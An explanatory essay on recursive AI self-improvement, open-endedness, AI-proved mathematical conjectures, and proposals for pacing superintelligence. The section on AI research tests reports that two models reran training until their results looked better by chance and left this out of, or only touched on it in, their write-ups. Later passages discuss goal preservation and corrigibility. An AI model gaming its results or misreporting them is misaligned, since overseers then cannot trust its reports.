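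Random assignment in experiments passes all four steps. In the 1920s, the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that researchers should choose at random which plots of land get which fertilizer, so that differences in soil wouldn't favour one treatment. Agricultural researchers took up the method. By 1948, British doctors had used it to test streptomycin against tuberculosis, and economists now use it too. Random assignment speeds up later discoveries because researchers waste less time building on treatments that don't work.

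The "system" in this case was a community of researchers. Whether an AI system keeps what it finds also depends on what we count as the system. A model whose weights never change keeps nothing when a task ends, but its operators may give it notes, its developers may train the next model on its results, and mathematicians may add its proofs to their literature. A structure the model finds can therefore become part of the larger process even if the model doesn't retain it.

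The fourth step is the hardest to check, because someone has to compare progress with the structure and without it.

### Novel and learnable

AI researchers have a related idea called open-endedness. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if an observer finds its output both novel and learnable. Their example is a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs novel but could never learn the principles behind them. An alien that already knew far more about flight could understand the designs but would find nothing novel in them. A student of aerospace engineering would find them both novel and learnable.

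The formal version uses ℓ(*t*, *T*), the observer's expected error in predicting the system's *T*th product after seeing the first *t*.

- **Novelty:** if *t* stays the same, there is always a later product with a larger error.
- **Learnability:** if *T* stays the same, the error falls as *t* rises.

The simplest formula that meets both conditions is ℓ(*t*, *T*) = *T* − *t*. With this formula, a student who has studied ten designs has an error of 10 on the twentieth and 20 on the thirtieth. After the student studies five more designs, the error on the twentieth falls to 5. A television showing random noise fails the novelty condition, because once a viewer has learned that every pattern is equally likely, later patterns are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that someone keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the learnability condition, because seeing the old channels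 doesn't help the viewer predict the next.

These conditions don't require the novelty to be large. The formula ℓ(*t*, *T*) = 1/2^*t* − 1/2^*T* also meets both, but after ten products the error on any later one is below 1/1,024. So a system could stay open-ended forever yet soon have almost nothing left to teach. Hänni's infinite endeavour is a stronger idea because it requires the total importance of what remains to be infinite.

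Real systems have run out of new abilities much sooner. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. They call AdA finitely open-ended.

Novelty in this definition is close to the first of the four steps, but learnability concerns the observer, not the system. AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, counts as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that beat even people who had studied its earlier ones, but it couldn't use those strategies for anything except Go. Conversely, a machine could pass all four steps and not be open-ended to us, because no human could follow its ideas.

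Hughes and colleagues argued that the language models of 2024 were not open-ended, because an observer who had fully learned their fixed training data would eventually find nothing new in their output. They allowed for two exceptions. Companies retrain models on new data, and a model might combine ideas in new ways while it works, as long as something outside it can check the results. The second exception has turned out to be important, particularly in mathematics.

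### Copied and original ideas

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski debated how soon general AI would arrive. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes ideas that a mind originates from ideas that it copies. Someone who reinvents an old idea without help has still originated it. He thinks children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then attach the word, whereas language models don't.

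This makes the first of the four steps harder to judge than it looks. Whoever has an idea that is new to the world must have originated it, but when a model produces an idea that already exists, an observer often can't tell whether the model reinvented it or learned it in training.

Benson-Tilsen gave less than a 4 percent chance that the work AI companies were doing at the time would lead to general AI by 2030. He thinks a strong mind needs several algorithmic ideas of a kind most people never have, so giving researchers ten times as much free time wouldn't produce ten times as many of these ideas. He also doubts that a model could learn such ideas from text. Mathematicians publish finished proofs and leave out most of the false starts and small hunches that led to them.

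According to Benson-Tilsen, Demski estimated about a 60 percent chance of general AI by 2030. Demski argued that companies had repeatedly raised the limit on what training could achieve. A model that only imitates text can at best match what people can write in large amounts. Training on human ratings raises the limit to what people can recognize as good. Training on problems with checkable answers raises it further, because no human has to judge the result.

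Beyond that, Demski suggested, a model might approach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from what people already know. (He credits the phrase to an attendee of an earlier debate.) He thought such a model would beat human experts at answering questions and might well be dangerous, even without much creativity. It might also go beyond deduction. In one experiment, researchers trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and it could sometimes write the function's code. Benson-Tilsen replied that the model had only named something it already had.

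Demski is right that deductive closure is a very high ceiling. In mathematics, it already contains every theorem that anyone will ever prove from the standard axioms. The difficulty is finding the proofs, because searching through every possible string of symbols would take far too long. To get deep into the closure, a model would need good new concepts, which Benson-Tilsen thinks it lacks. Reaching the ceiling would therefore take more creativity than the word "deductive" suggests.

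Demski admitted that the models he used were nowhere near finding new ways to think. They could explain category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, as well as a textbook, but they made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in a slightly new way. When he asked for a proof of a new theorem, he usually got one that looked plausible but assumed what it was supposed to prove. The only change in newer models was that the mistakes were harder to spot. He blamed this mainly on training that rewarded models for satisfying the user, which discouraged them from admitting that they didn't know.

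The example about new theorems is now out of date. AI systems have since proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. A computer checked every step of these proofs and would have rejected any that assumed its own conclusion. The category theory example is also out of date as a claim about what AI can do, because nobody could prove such conjectures by applying textbook knowledge only in textbook ways.

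### Two proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture is about networks in which every point needs a colour, and every link has a rule that pairs each colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, it is easy to find by trying each colour on one point, because the rules then settle the colours of its neighbours, their neighbours and so on. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes very hard if a few rules have to be broken, and that with enough colours it is NP-hard even to tell a network in which 99 percent of the rules can hold from one in which at most 1 percent can. NP-hard means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for thousands of others that seem intractable.

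The theorem has consequences for many other problems. One is to split the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s always gets at least about 87.8 percent of the best possible number. The theorem implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

Scott Aaronson's October 2026 blog post *The Mathocalypse* reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. Few people are better placed to judge whether it is new. Constructions in this field are often recipes for turning one problem into another so that the difficulty of the first carries over to the second, and such a recipe is a thinking-structure. By Benson-Tilsen's definition, an AI that invents a construction nobody had before has originated it. The new construction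 also counts against Byrnes's March 2026 argument that language models hadn't come up with useful new ways to frame mathematical problems.

The construction passes the second step for mathematics as a whole, because the proof is public and has a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The model that found it, however, might need notes or further training to keep it. It is too early to know whether the construction passes the other two steps. Mathematicians often adapt a good construction to other problems, but this usually takes longer than two months.

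The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a less clear case. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function, which determine how closely the prime numbers follow a smooth pattern. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", but Alpöge guided the approach at first, so some of the main ideas may be human.

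The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community certified it the next day, which established that the theorem is true but not whether the proof contains a new way to think. The proof is too long for anyone to learn a way of thinking from it. A 76,000-line version, less than half a percent of the original length, appeared five days after the release. Michael Rubinstein reported that an outside mathematician had confirmed both versions with computer checks. The short version is much closer to something people could study, though part of the reduction may just come from tidier code.

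Mathematicians can use the result straight away, without reading the proof. It also covers a generalized form of the hypothesis, for a family of similar functions. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could show that it always worked only by assuming this generalized form, which is now a theorem. Miller's test relies only on the hypothesis being true, so this isn't an example of reusing an idea from the proof. The generalized form is slightly better evidence of reuse, because the argument works for more than one function, but the functions are closely related.

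### Research that no machine can check

A mathematical AI can use a proof checker to check whether it has succeeded. Most research has no comparable test, and AI has done much worse at it.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of GPU time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them for a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. Their results had to compete with a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had internet access or had seen the paper about that invention.

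Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it made training slower. At similar training times, the figure fell to 15 percent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods it had access to, so neither model passed the first step.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until their methods looked better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns at all. If a research community kept such results, its later work would rely on improvements that were due to chance.

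Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably memorized the human paper. They did better but still didn't match it, so having the right idea was not enough. Fable 5.1 tried the human method and gave up after several failed experiments. The test covers only one invention, and another might have suited the models better.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two papers submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet public. For each question, the agent got six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. The agent did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both of its papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of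 6.

The papers had worse problems than a lack of originality. One scored 3 out of 4 for originality, its highest mark for content, and the other scored 2. The reviewers found some new methods, though most of the work built on earlier research. The agents had proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken, but they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, decided the ideas didn't work, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and they finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

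This matters for the second step, because an agent has to recognize a good structure to keep it and reuse it later. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol made almost all the same mistakes when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with it.

Agents do much better when they have a score to improve. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 beat the record for quickly training a small network to recognize images. The company Prime Intellect ran a similar contest, in which agents tried to train a small language model in fewer steps. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the other models. But none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques in the winning runs all resembled published ones.

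Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, told Schlak in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (2026) that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification." If an AI can't tell whether its last change was good, its self-improvement may stop after one round. The difficulty of verification would also explain why AI looks so much more creative in mathematics than in research. Another possible reason is that the research tests used models that companies have since replaced with stronger ones, so the difference between the two fields may already be smaller.

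Keeping what one learns is a separate difficulty. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, July 2026) introduced a test that uses a complicated board game to measure whether a model gets better by trying again. The results suggested that AI struggles to learn from experience.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

Some systems are designed to keep their discoveries. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the search continues from the best ones. One of its discoveries is a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The best earlier method of this kind, which Volker Strassen published in 1969, needs 49.

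The method saves one multiplication in 49, and the saving grows when programmers apply it repeatedly, treating a large table as a four-by-four table of smaller ones. For a table with 1,024 rows and columns, five rounds take 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, about 10 percent fewer. The method is new, people can keep it, and it works on tables of many sizes. AlphaEvolve also found a faster way to run part of the training of Gemini, the language model it uses, which cut Gemini's training time by about 1 percent. This brings later discoveries slightly sooner by saving computing time, but it doesn't give Gemini a better way to look for ideas.

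The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, starts with a simple coding agent that edits its own code to produce a new version. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks. Working versions go into an archive, and any of them can become the parent of another, so a version that scores badly may still lead to a good one later. The developers reported that the system's score rose from 20 to 50 percent on one set of tasks and from 14 to 31 percent on another.

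The agent improved through changes such as better tools for editing files and a habit of trying several solutions before choosing one. Human programmers already knew about these, and the underlying language model's training data very likely described them, so they are new only to the agent. The archive keeps them, and some still helped when the developers switched to a different language model. The same agent solves the tasks and edits the code, so it could become better at improving itself, as Eurisko could in principle.

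But Kirgis and colleagues, and Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, point out that there is something each of these systems cannot change. Their successors can change more of the process, but none of those described below can change everything.

| System | What it can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Programs that solve a given problem | The search procedure and the scoring |
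| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code and tools | The language model, the test tasks and the rules of the archive |
| Hyperagents | Also the part that writes the modifications | Parts of the outer search and testing |
| Hierarchical Self-Improvement | The strategy of the part that makes changes | An outer layer that anchors the process |
| AIDE² | A research agent's tools and instructions | The program that improves the agent, during the main run |

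*Hyperagents* (2026) goes furthest towards removing the fixed layer that Yudkowsky called protected. It combines the part that does the task and the part that makes new agents into one program that can rewrite both. It also applies this design to tasks other than coding.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement, so these systems have to test their changes. Keeping the tests fixed prevents a system from raising its score by making the test easier, but it also limits what the system can discover. An agent that keeps only what raises its score on programming tasks will discard an idea that helps only with chemistry. People still choose the problems, whereas in an ongoing foom new ways of thinking would also lead to new problems to work on.

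### Whether the gains compound

Zhang and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no deployed system had convincingly improved its own ability to improve. A rising score doesn't show this, because a fixed procedure can also produce a series of better agents. The best agent may not even be the best parent. According to Liu and colleagues, experiments with the Huxley-Gödel Machine showed that an agent's score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants do. That system therefore estimates the value of an agent from its whole line of descendants, a measure that *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) calls clade-level meta-productivity. (A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants.)

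Researchers can test the fourth step directly by giving an old improver and a new one the same agent to work on, with the same budget, and seeing which makes more progress. Liu and colleagues review several tests of this kind. Hyperagents keeps the improver unchanged and measures how much it raises the performance of a common starting agent when it can try only a fixed number of candidates. This is a fair way to compare improvers, although one may use far more computing power per candidate than another.

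The most encouraging result comes from a system called MetaRSI-v1. In its second round of improvement, a version with an updated improver gained 7.2 points, while a version with the original improver gained 4.9. Over five rounds, they gained 26.2 and 20.7 points in total. So the system became better at improving itself, at least in this setting. However, those budgets exclude the resources used to update the improver, which could offset some of the advantage.

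The gains also shrank from round to round, with or without the update. To compound, they would have to grow, or each round would have to take less time. Shrinking gains can still add up without limit if they shrink slowly enough, but five rounds are too few to show whether these would.

AIDE² gave a less encouraging result. During the main run, a fixed outer program had repeatedly rewritten a research agent. The researchers then gave the outer program's job to one of the agents it had discovered, and compared that agent with the original program from the same starting point. Over three runs of 50 steps each, their final scores averaged about 0.780 and 0.782, too close to show a difference. The agent had become better at research without becoming noticeably better at improving a research agent.

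Liu and colleagues conclude that such experiments are evidence only about particular settings. Systems that get better at making improvements over a few generations won't necessarily keep accelerating, and checking each change may take more work as systems get more complicated.

A loop that includes people may already be compounding. The strongest evidence that AI speeds up later discoveries is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, largely because of AI. But AI could do this mostly by writing code and running experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, post-trained a smaller model, Luna, with fairly little instruction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, and that people made only a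 single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Those few decisions could still include most of the new ways of thinking. Anthropic said this four months before the Unique Games proof, in which an AI produced the new construction.

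## What an unending process means for AI safety

Hänni's seventh note, *alignment is infinite*, argues that alignment is not a single task if ways of thinking keep changing forever. The alignment problem is usually stated as the single task of giving a very capable AI aims that people would endorse.

### Big and small problems

Hänni's "big alignment problem" is to keep things going well while thinking improves without end. He believes this is an infinite endeavour, so any finite amount of progress leaves it far from finished. The problem extends beyond AI, since a civilization can also adopt a new way of thinking and come to regret it.

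Small alignment problems do have solutions. One such problem is to create a system that is smarter than present-day humanity and that it would be fine to create. Hänni's simplest answer is to wait, because humanity next year will be such a system. It may still destroy itself, but it won't be more inclined to than humanity is now. Other candidates are people with genes modified to make them somewhat smarter than anyone alive, and a human mind copied onto a computer and run in a carefully chosen setting.

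Another small problem is to end the present period, in which Hänni thinks AI creates an unusually high risk of losing nearly everything worthwhile. This might not require a new theory of minds. If building an AI smarter than humanity is a very bad idea, people could come to understand that and ban it. Hänni thinks there is probably a 100,000-word text that could end the period, for example by making the case for a ban. He tentatively puts the chance that people could write one, if they tried, at more than 1 in 10,000. That is a low figure for a problem he calls "quite solvable", and even if a finite solution exists, people may not find it in time.

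### Why understanding comes late

Hänni thinks nobody can solve the big problem in advance, mainly because people rarely have a good understanding of a new way of thinking before they use it. By the time they can see it clearly enough to analyse, it is usually already in use or about to be. Understanding it also tends to require trying it out, if only in a laboratory.

He gives three examples. A bright person in 1900 could hardly have known to prepare for the internet, let alone worked out how to manage it. Before Euclid's time, the only good way to understand the axiomatic method was to develop it. Language is the hardest case, because people without language could not have discussed what it might do to them.

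People have also sometimes prepared in time. Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nine years before Fermi's reactor ran, and Fermi's team knew how to stop the reaction. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar to agree on safety rules for combining DNA from different species, before any company sold a product made that way. These examples don't contradict Hänni, who claims only that understanding comes late in many cases. The big problem stays open as long as some important structures keep arriving before anyone is ready for them.

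Hänni thinks people should develop methods that work across many cases, as mathematicians do for their problems, instead of handling every case from scratch. He also points out that some ways of gaining ability are safer than others. Studying algebraic geometry, wiring artificial neurons into one's brain and building an AI to do the mathematics might all produce the same gain, but with very different risks.

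### A finite method for every new case

Someone who accepts all this might still hope for a fixed method that deals with each new structure as it appears, much as Byrnes thinks one learning algorithm can find endless mathematical concepts. Hänni replies that this is roughly the question of whether a fixed method could do all of mathematics, and that in both cases the method would have to keep developing its own thinking. Adding a method for choosing methods wouldn't help, because that choice is no easier. Besides denying that anyone could prove the future safe, he thinks that handling gains in ability even fairly well takes new thought each time.

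Drug testing suggests that he may be too pessimistic about fixed procedures. Regulators require companies to try a drug on a few people before many, and to compare it with an alternative by assigning patients at random. This procedure has worked for thousands of drugs that its inventors never imagined. It limits the harm while researchers find out what a drug does. A similar rule for new ways of thinking could be finite even if the research it required never ended.

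But a drug trial rarely changes how the researchers reason. A new way of thinking might change what its judges count as evidence or as a good outcome, and it could pass the test partly for that reason. The people running the procedure would have to watch for this, and they would need more than the procedure itself to know how.

### Goals that survive self-modification

Perhaps an AI could change everything about how it thinks and still want the same things. It would often have a reason to keep its goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions share it, as *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) explains. There are exceptions. For example, an agent might choose to become one that always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it.

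An AI may want to preserve its goal without knowing how, and researchers ran into a mathematical obstacle. Suppose an AI will hand over to a successor only if it can prove that everything the successor does will be safe, and the successor acts only when it has proved that an action is safe. The first AI then has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, closely related to Gödel's, implies that a consistent system of axioms can't prove this about itself in general. The AI could prove it about a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could prove it only about one with still weaker axioms, so the machines would have to rely on weaker and weaker mathematics even as they improved in other ways.

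In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a reasoner that avoids this difficulty by using probabilities. It might give each possible value of a distant digit of pi a 10 percent chance until it has time to calculate the digit. It can also come to trust its own later beliefs without first proving them correct. Everitt and colleagues called the model impressive and said that it avoids the obstacle for agents reasoning about improved versions of themselves.

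That result is about trusting beliefs, but a goal can go wrong in other ways, such as when its meaning shifts. An answer in the forum discussion *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* gives the example of an AI that keeps learning and concludes that what people mean by "human" mostly applies to some artificial minds too. The AI would still be pursuing the goal it was given, as it understood the words.

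People have had the same trouble with their own goals. Doctors have long held that they must not take vital organs from a living patient, and a stopped heart and no breathing were once enough to show that a patient had died. Then ventilators kept patients breathing after their brains had permanently stopped working, and doctors had to decide what counted as death. They were still committed to the rule, but that commitment couldn't settle the new cases. If foom keeps producing new concepts, even an AI with perfectly stable goals would face such decisions indefinitely.

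Stability can also do harm, because an AI that protects its goals from change will protect mistaken ones too, including those its makers want to correct. For this reason Everitt and colleagues list corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to let people fix it, as a problem separate from reliably keeping its goals. The work on self-modifying agents removed an obstacle to preserving goals, but it leaves open which goals to preserve and how to apply them to things nobody has thought of yet.

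### AI systems that keep doing the safety work

If alignment work never ends, AI systems might do it, but Hänni thinks his argument should trouble anyone who hopes that AI will solve alignment once and for all. Even if the problem were finite, he expects it would be among the last that anyone solved, around the time mathematics and technology were finished. By then, there would be little left to use an AI for.

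A more careful version of the hope is that AI systems would handle each new challenge as it came, forever. Hänni admits that his published notes don't rule this out. He expects such futures would nearly always end with AI systems pursuing their own affairs and almost nothing human going on, but he left the argument for later notes. He also thinks that building an AI guardian that stays ahead of humanity indefinitely would be incredibly difficult at the least, and will probably never be a good idea. The guardian would have the big alignment problem too, since it would have to keep deciding how to change itself.

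The fact that the work never ends is no reason to think AI would do it worse than people. It matters more whether the first systems to take it over are trustworthy and whether anyone can check that they are. Ord warns that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all the systems that came after it. He also expects AI-driven research to speed up the creation of risks more than efforts to reduce them. AI has so far done its best research on questions where a machine can check the answer, and few questions about whether a successor is safe can be checked that way.

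AI companies haven't yet handed over this much. OpenAI said in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities and that agents did very little of the high-level planning (Fortune, 2026). More than half of the tasks that agents completed in four to eight hours needed human help at least once. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants to automate research in a way that "keeps people a part of the continued improvement process", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*. That would avoid the future Hänni fears only if people still understood enough to contribute.

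### One threshold or limits that move

Hänni proposes a ban with a single threshold, forbidding any AI that is smarter than humanity and separate from it. The ban suits the small problem of ending the present danger, but it would leave the big problem open, because people would still have to decide how to change their own thinking and whether to keep the ban as they became more capable.

The alternative is a series of limits that people revise as they learn more. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed this on 30 November 2026 in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. One of their reasons is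 that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

Moving limits on AI fit Hänni's point that understanding comes late. If people can understand a new way of thinking only once it exists, it helps to stop and study one level of AI before allowing the next. This reasoning doesn't depend on thinking having no end, and Hänni would probably find moving limits too permissive.

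The weakness is that a limit may not limit anything if it can always move. In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Stephen Downes (2026), who writes about learning and technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits". Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they didn't say where the threshold should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Until companies settle those questions, Downes has a point.

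### Perplexity as a yardstick

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*, and perplexity = *e*^loss.

A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight words. Real models predict pieces of words. A lower perplexity means better predictions. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge amount of data, and that other training methods mainly put that intelligence to use.

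Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures, offered to work on shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool. But he wrote that basing a limit on loss has drawbacks that a complete set of rules would have to make up for. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Anthropic warned that a limit would give companies a reason to do more of that later training, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could spend the time looking for better training methods, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

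A measure taken before that stage can miss a lot, as OpenAI's models show. Lorica reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that perplexity hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Models learned to reason at length in that time, so a limit on perplexity alone could have missed one of the largest recent changes in how AI thinks.

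Companies could also game such a limit, which would forbid low perplexity, by giving a capable model high perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, which makes its perplexity on that text infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one.

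Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms that the limit barred them from using. If the limit loosened, or someone stole the algorithms, AI could advance suddenly. This is a particular problem for limits that are meant to change. They would therefore restrict progress on algorithms too, but even without that restriction they support the proposal as a first standard that companies could improve.

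Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity has a floor and that nobody knows where it is. No predictor, however intelligent, can get a perplexity below 2 on a record of fair coin tosses, and ordinary text is partly unpredictable too. Models could approach the floor and still keep finding better ways to think. If they did, companies that kept revising their limits would eventually have to replace perplexity as the measure too.

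### Reporting generation times

Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, or how long each round of AI-assisted improvement takes. He is most interested in the rounds that train a new model from scratch and the later rounds that train it on problems whose answers a computer can check.

These figures would show how quickly any limit needed revising. Suppose a safety review takes three months. If a new generation arrives every six months, reviewers can finish before the next one arrives. If the generation time falls to one month, they will be three generations behind when they finish. Generation times wouldn't show how much each generation achieved, so companies would have to report that too. A company also runs many loops at once, some lasting years and others seconds, and could choose to report a slow one.

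Ord also mentions enforced pauses at particular levels of capability. Requiring a pause in every round would go further, because it would set a minimum generation time, which would rule out growth to infinity by a fixed date. Growth could still be dangerously fast. Ord notes that if AI only made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress. Each pause would give people some time to study how the new system thinks, but how long it should last would depend on what they found.
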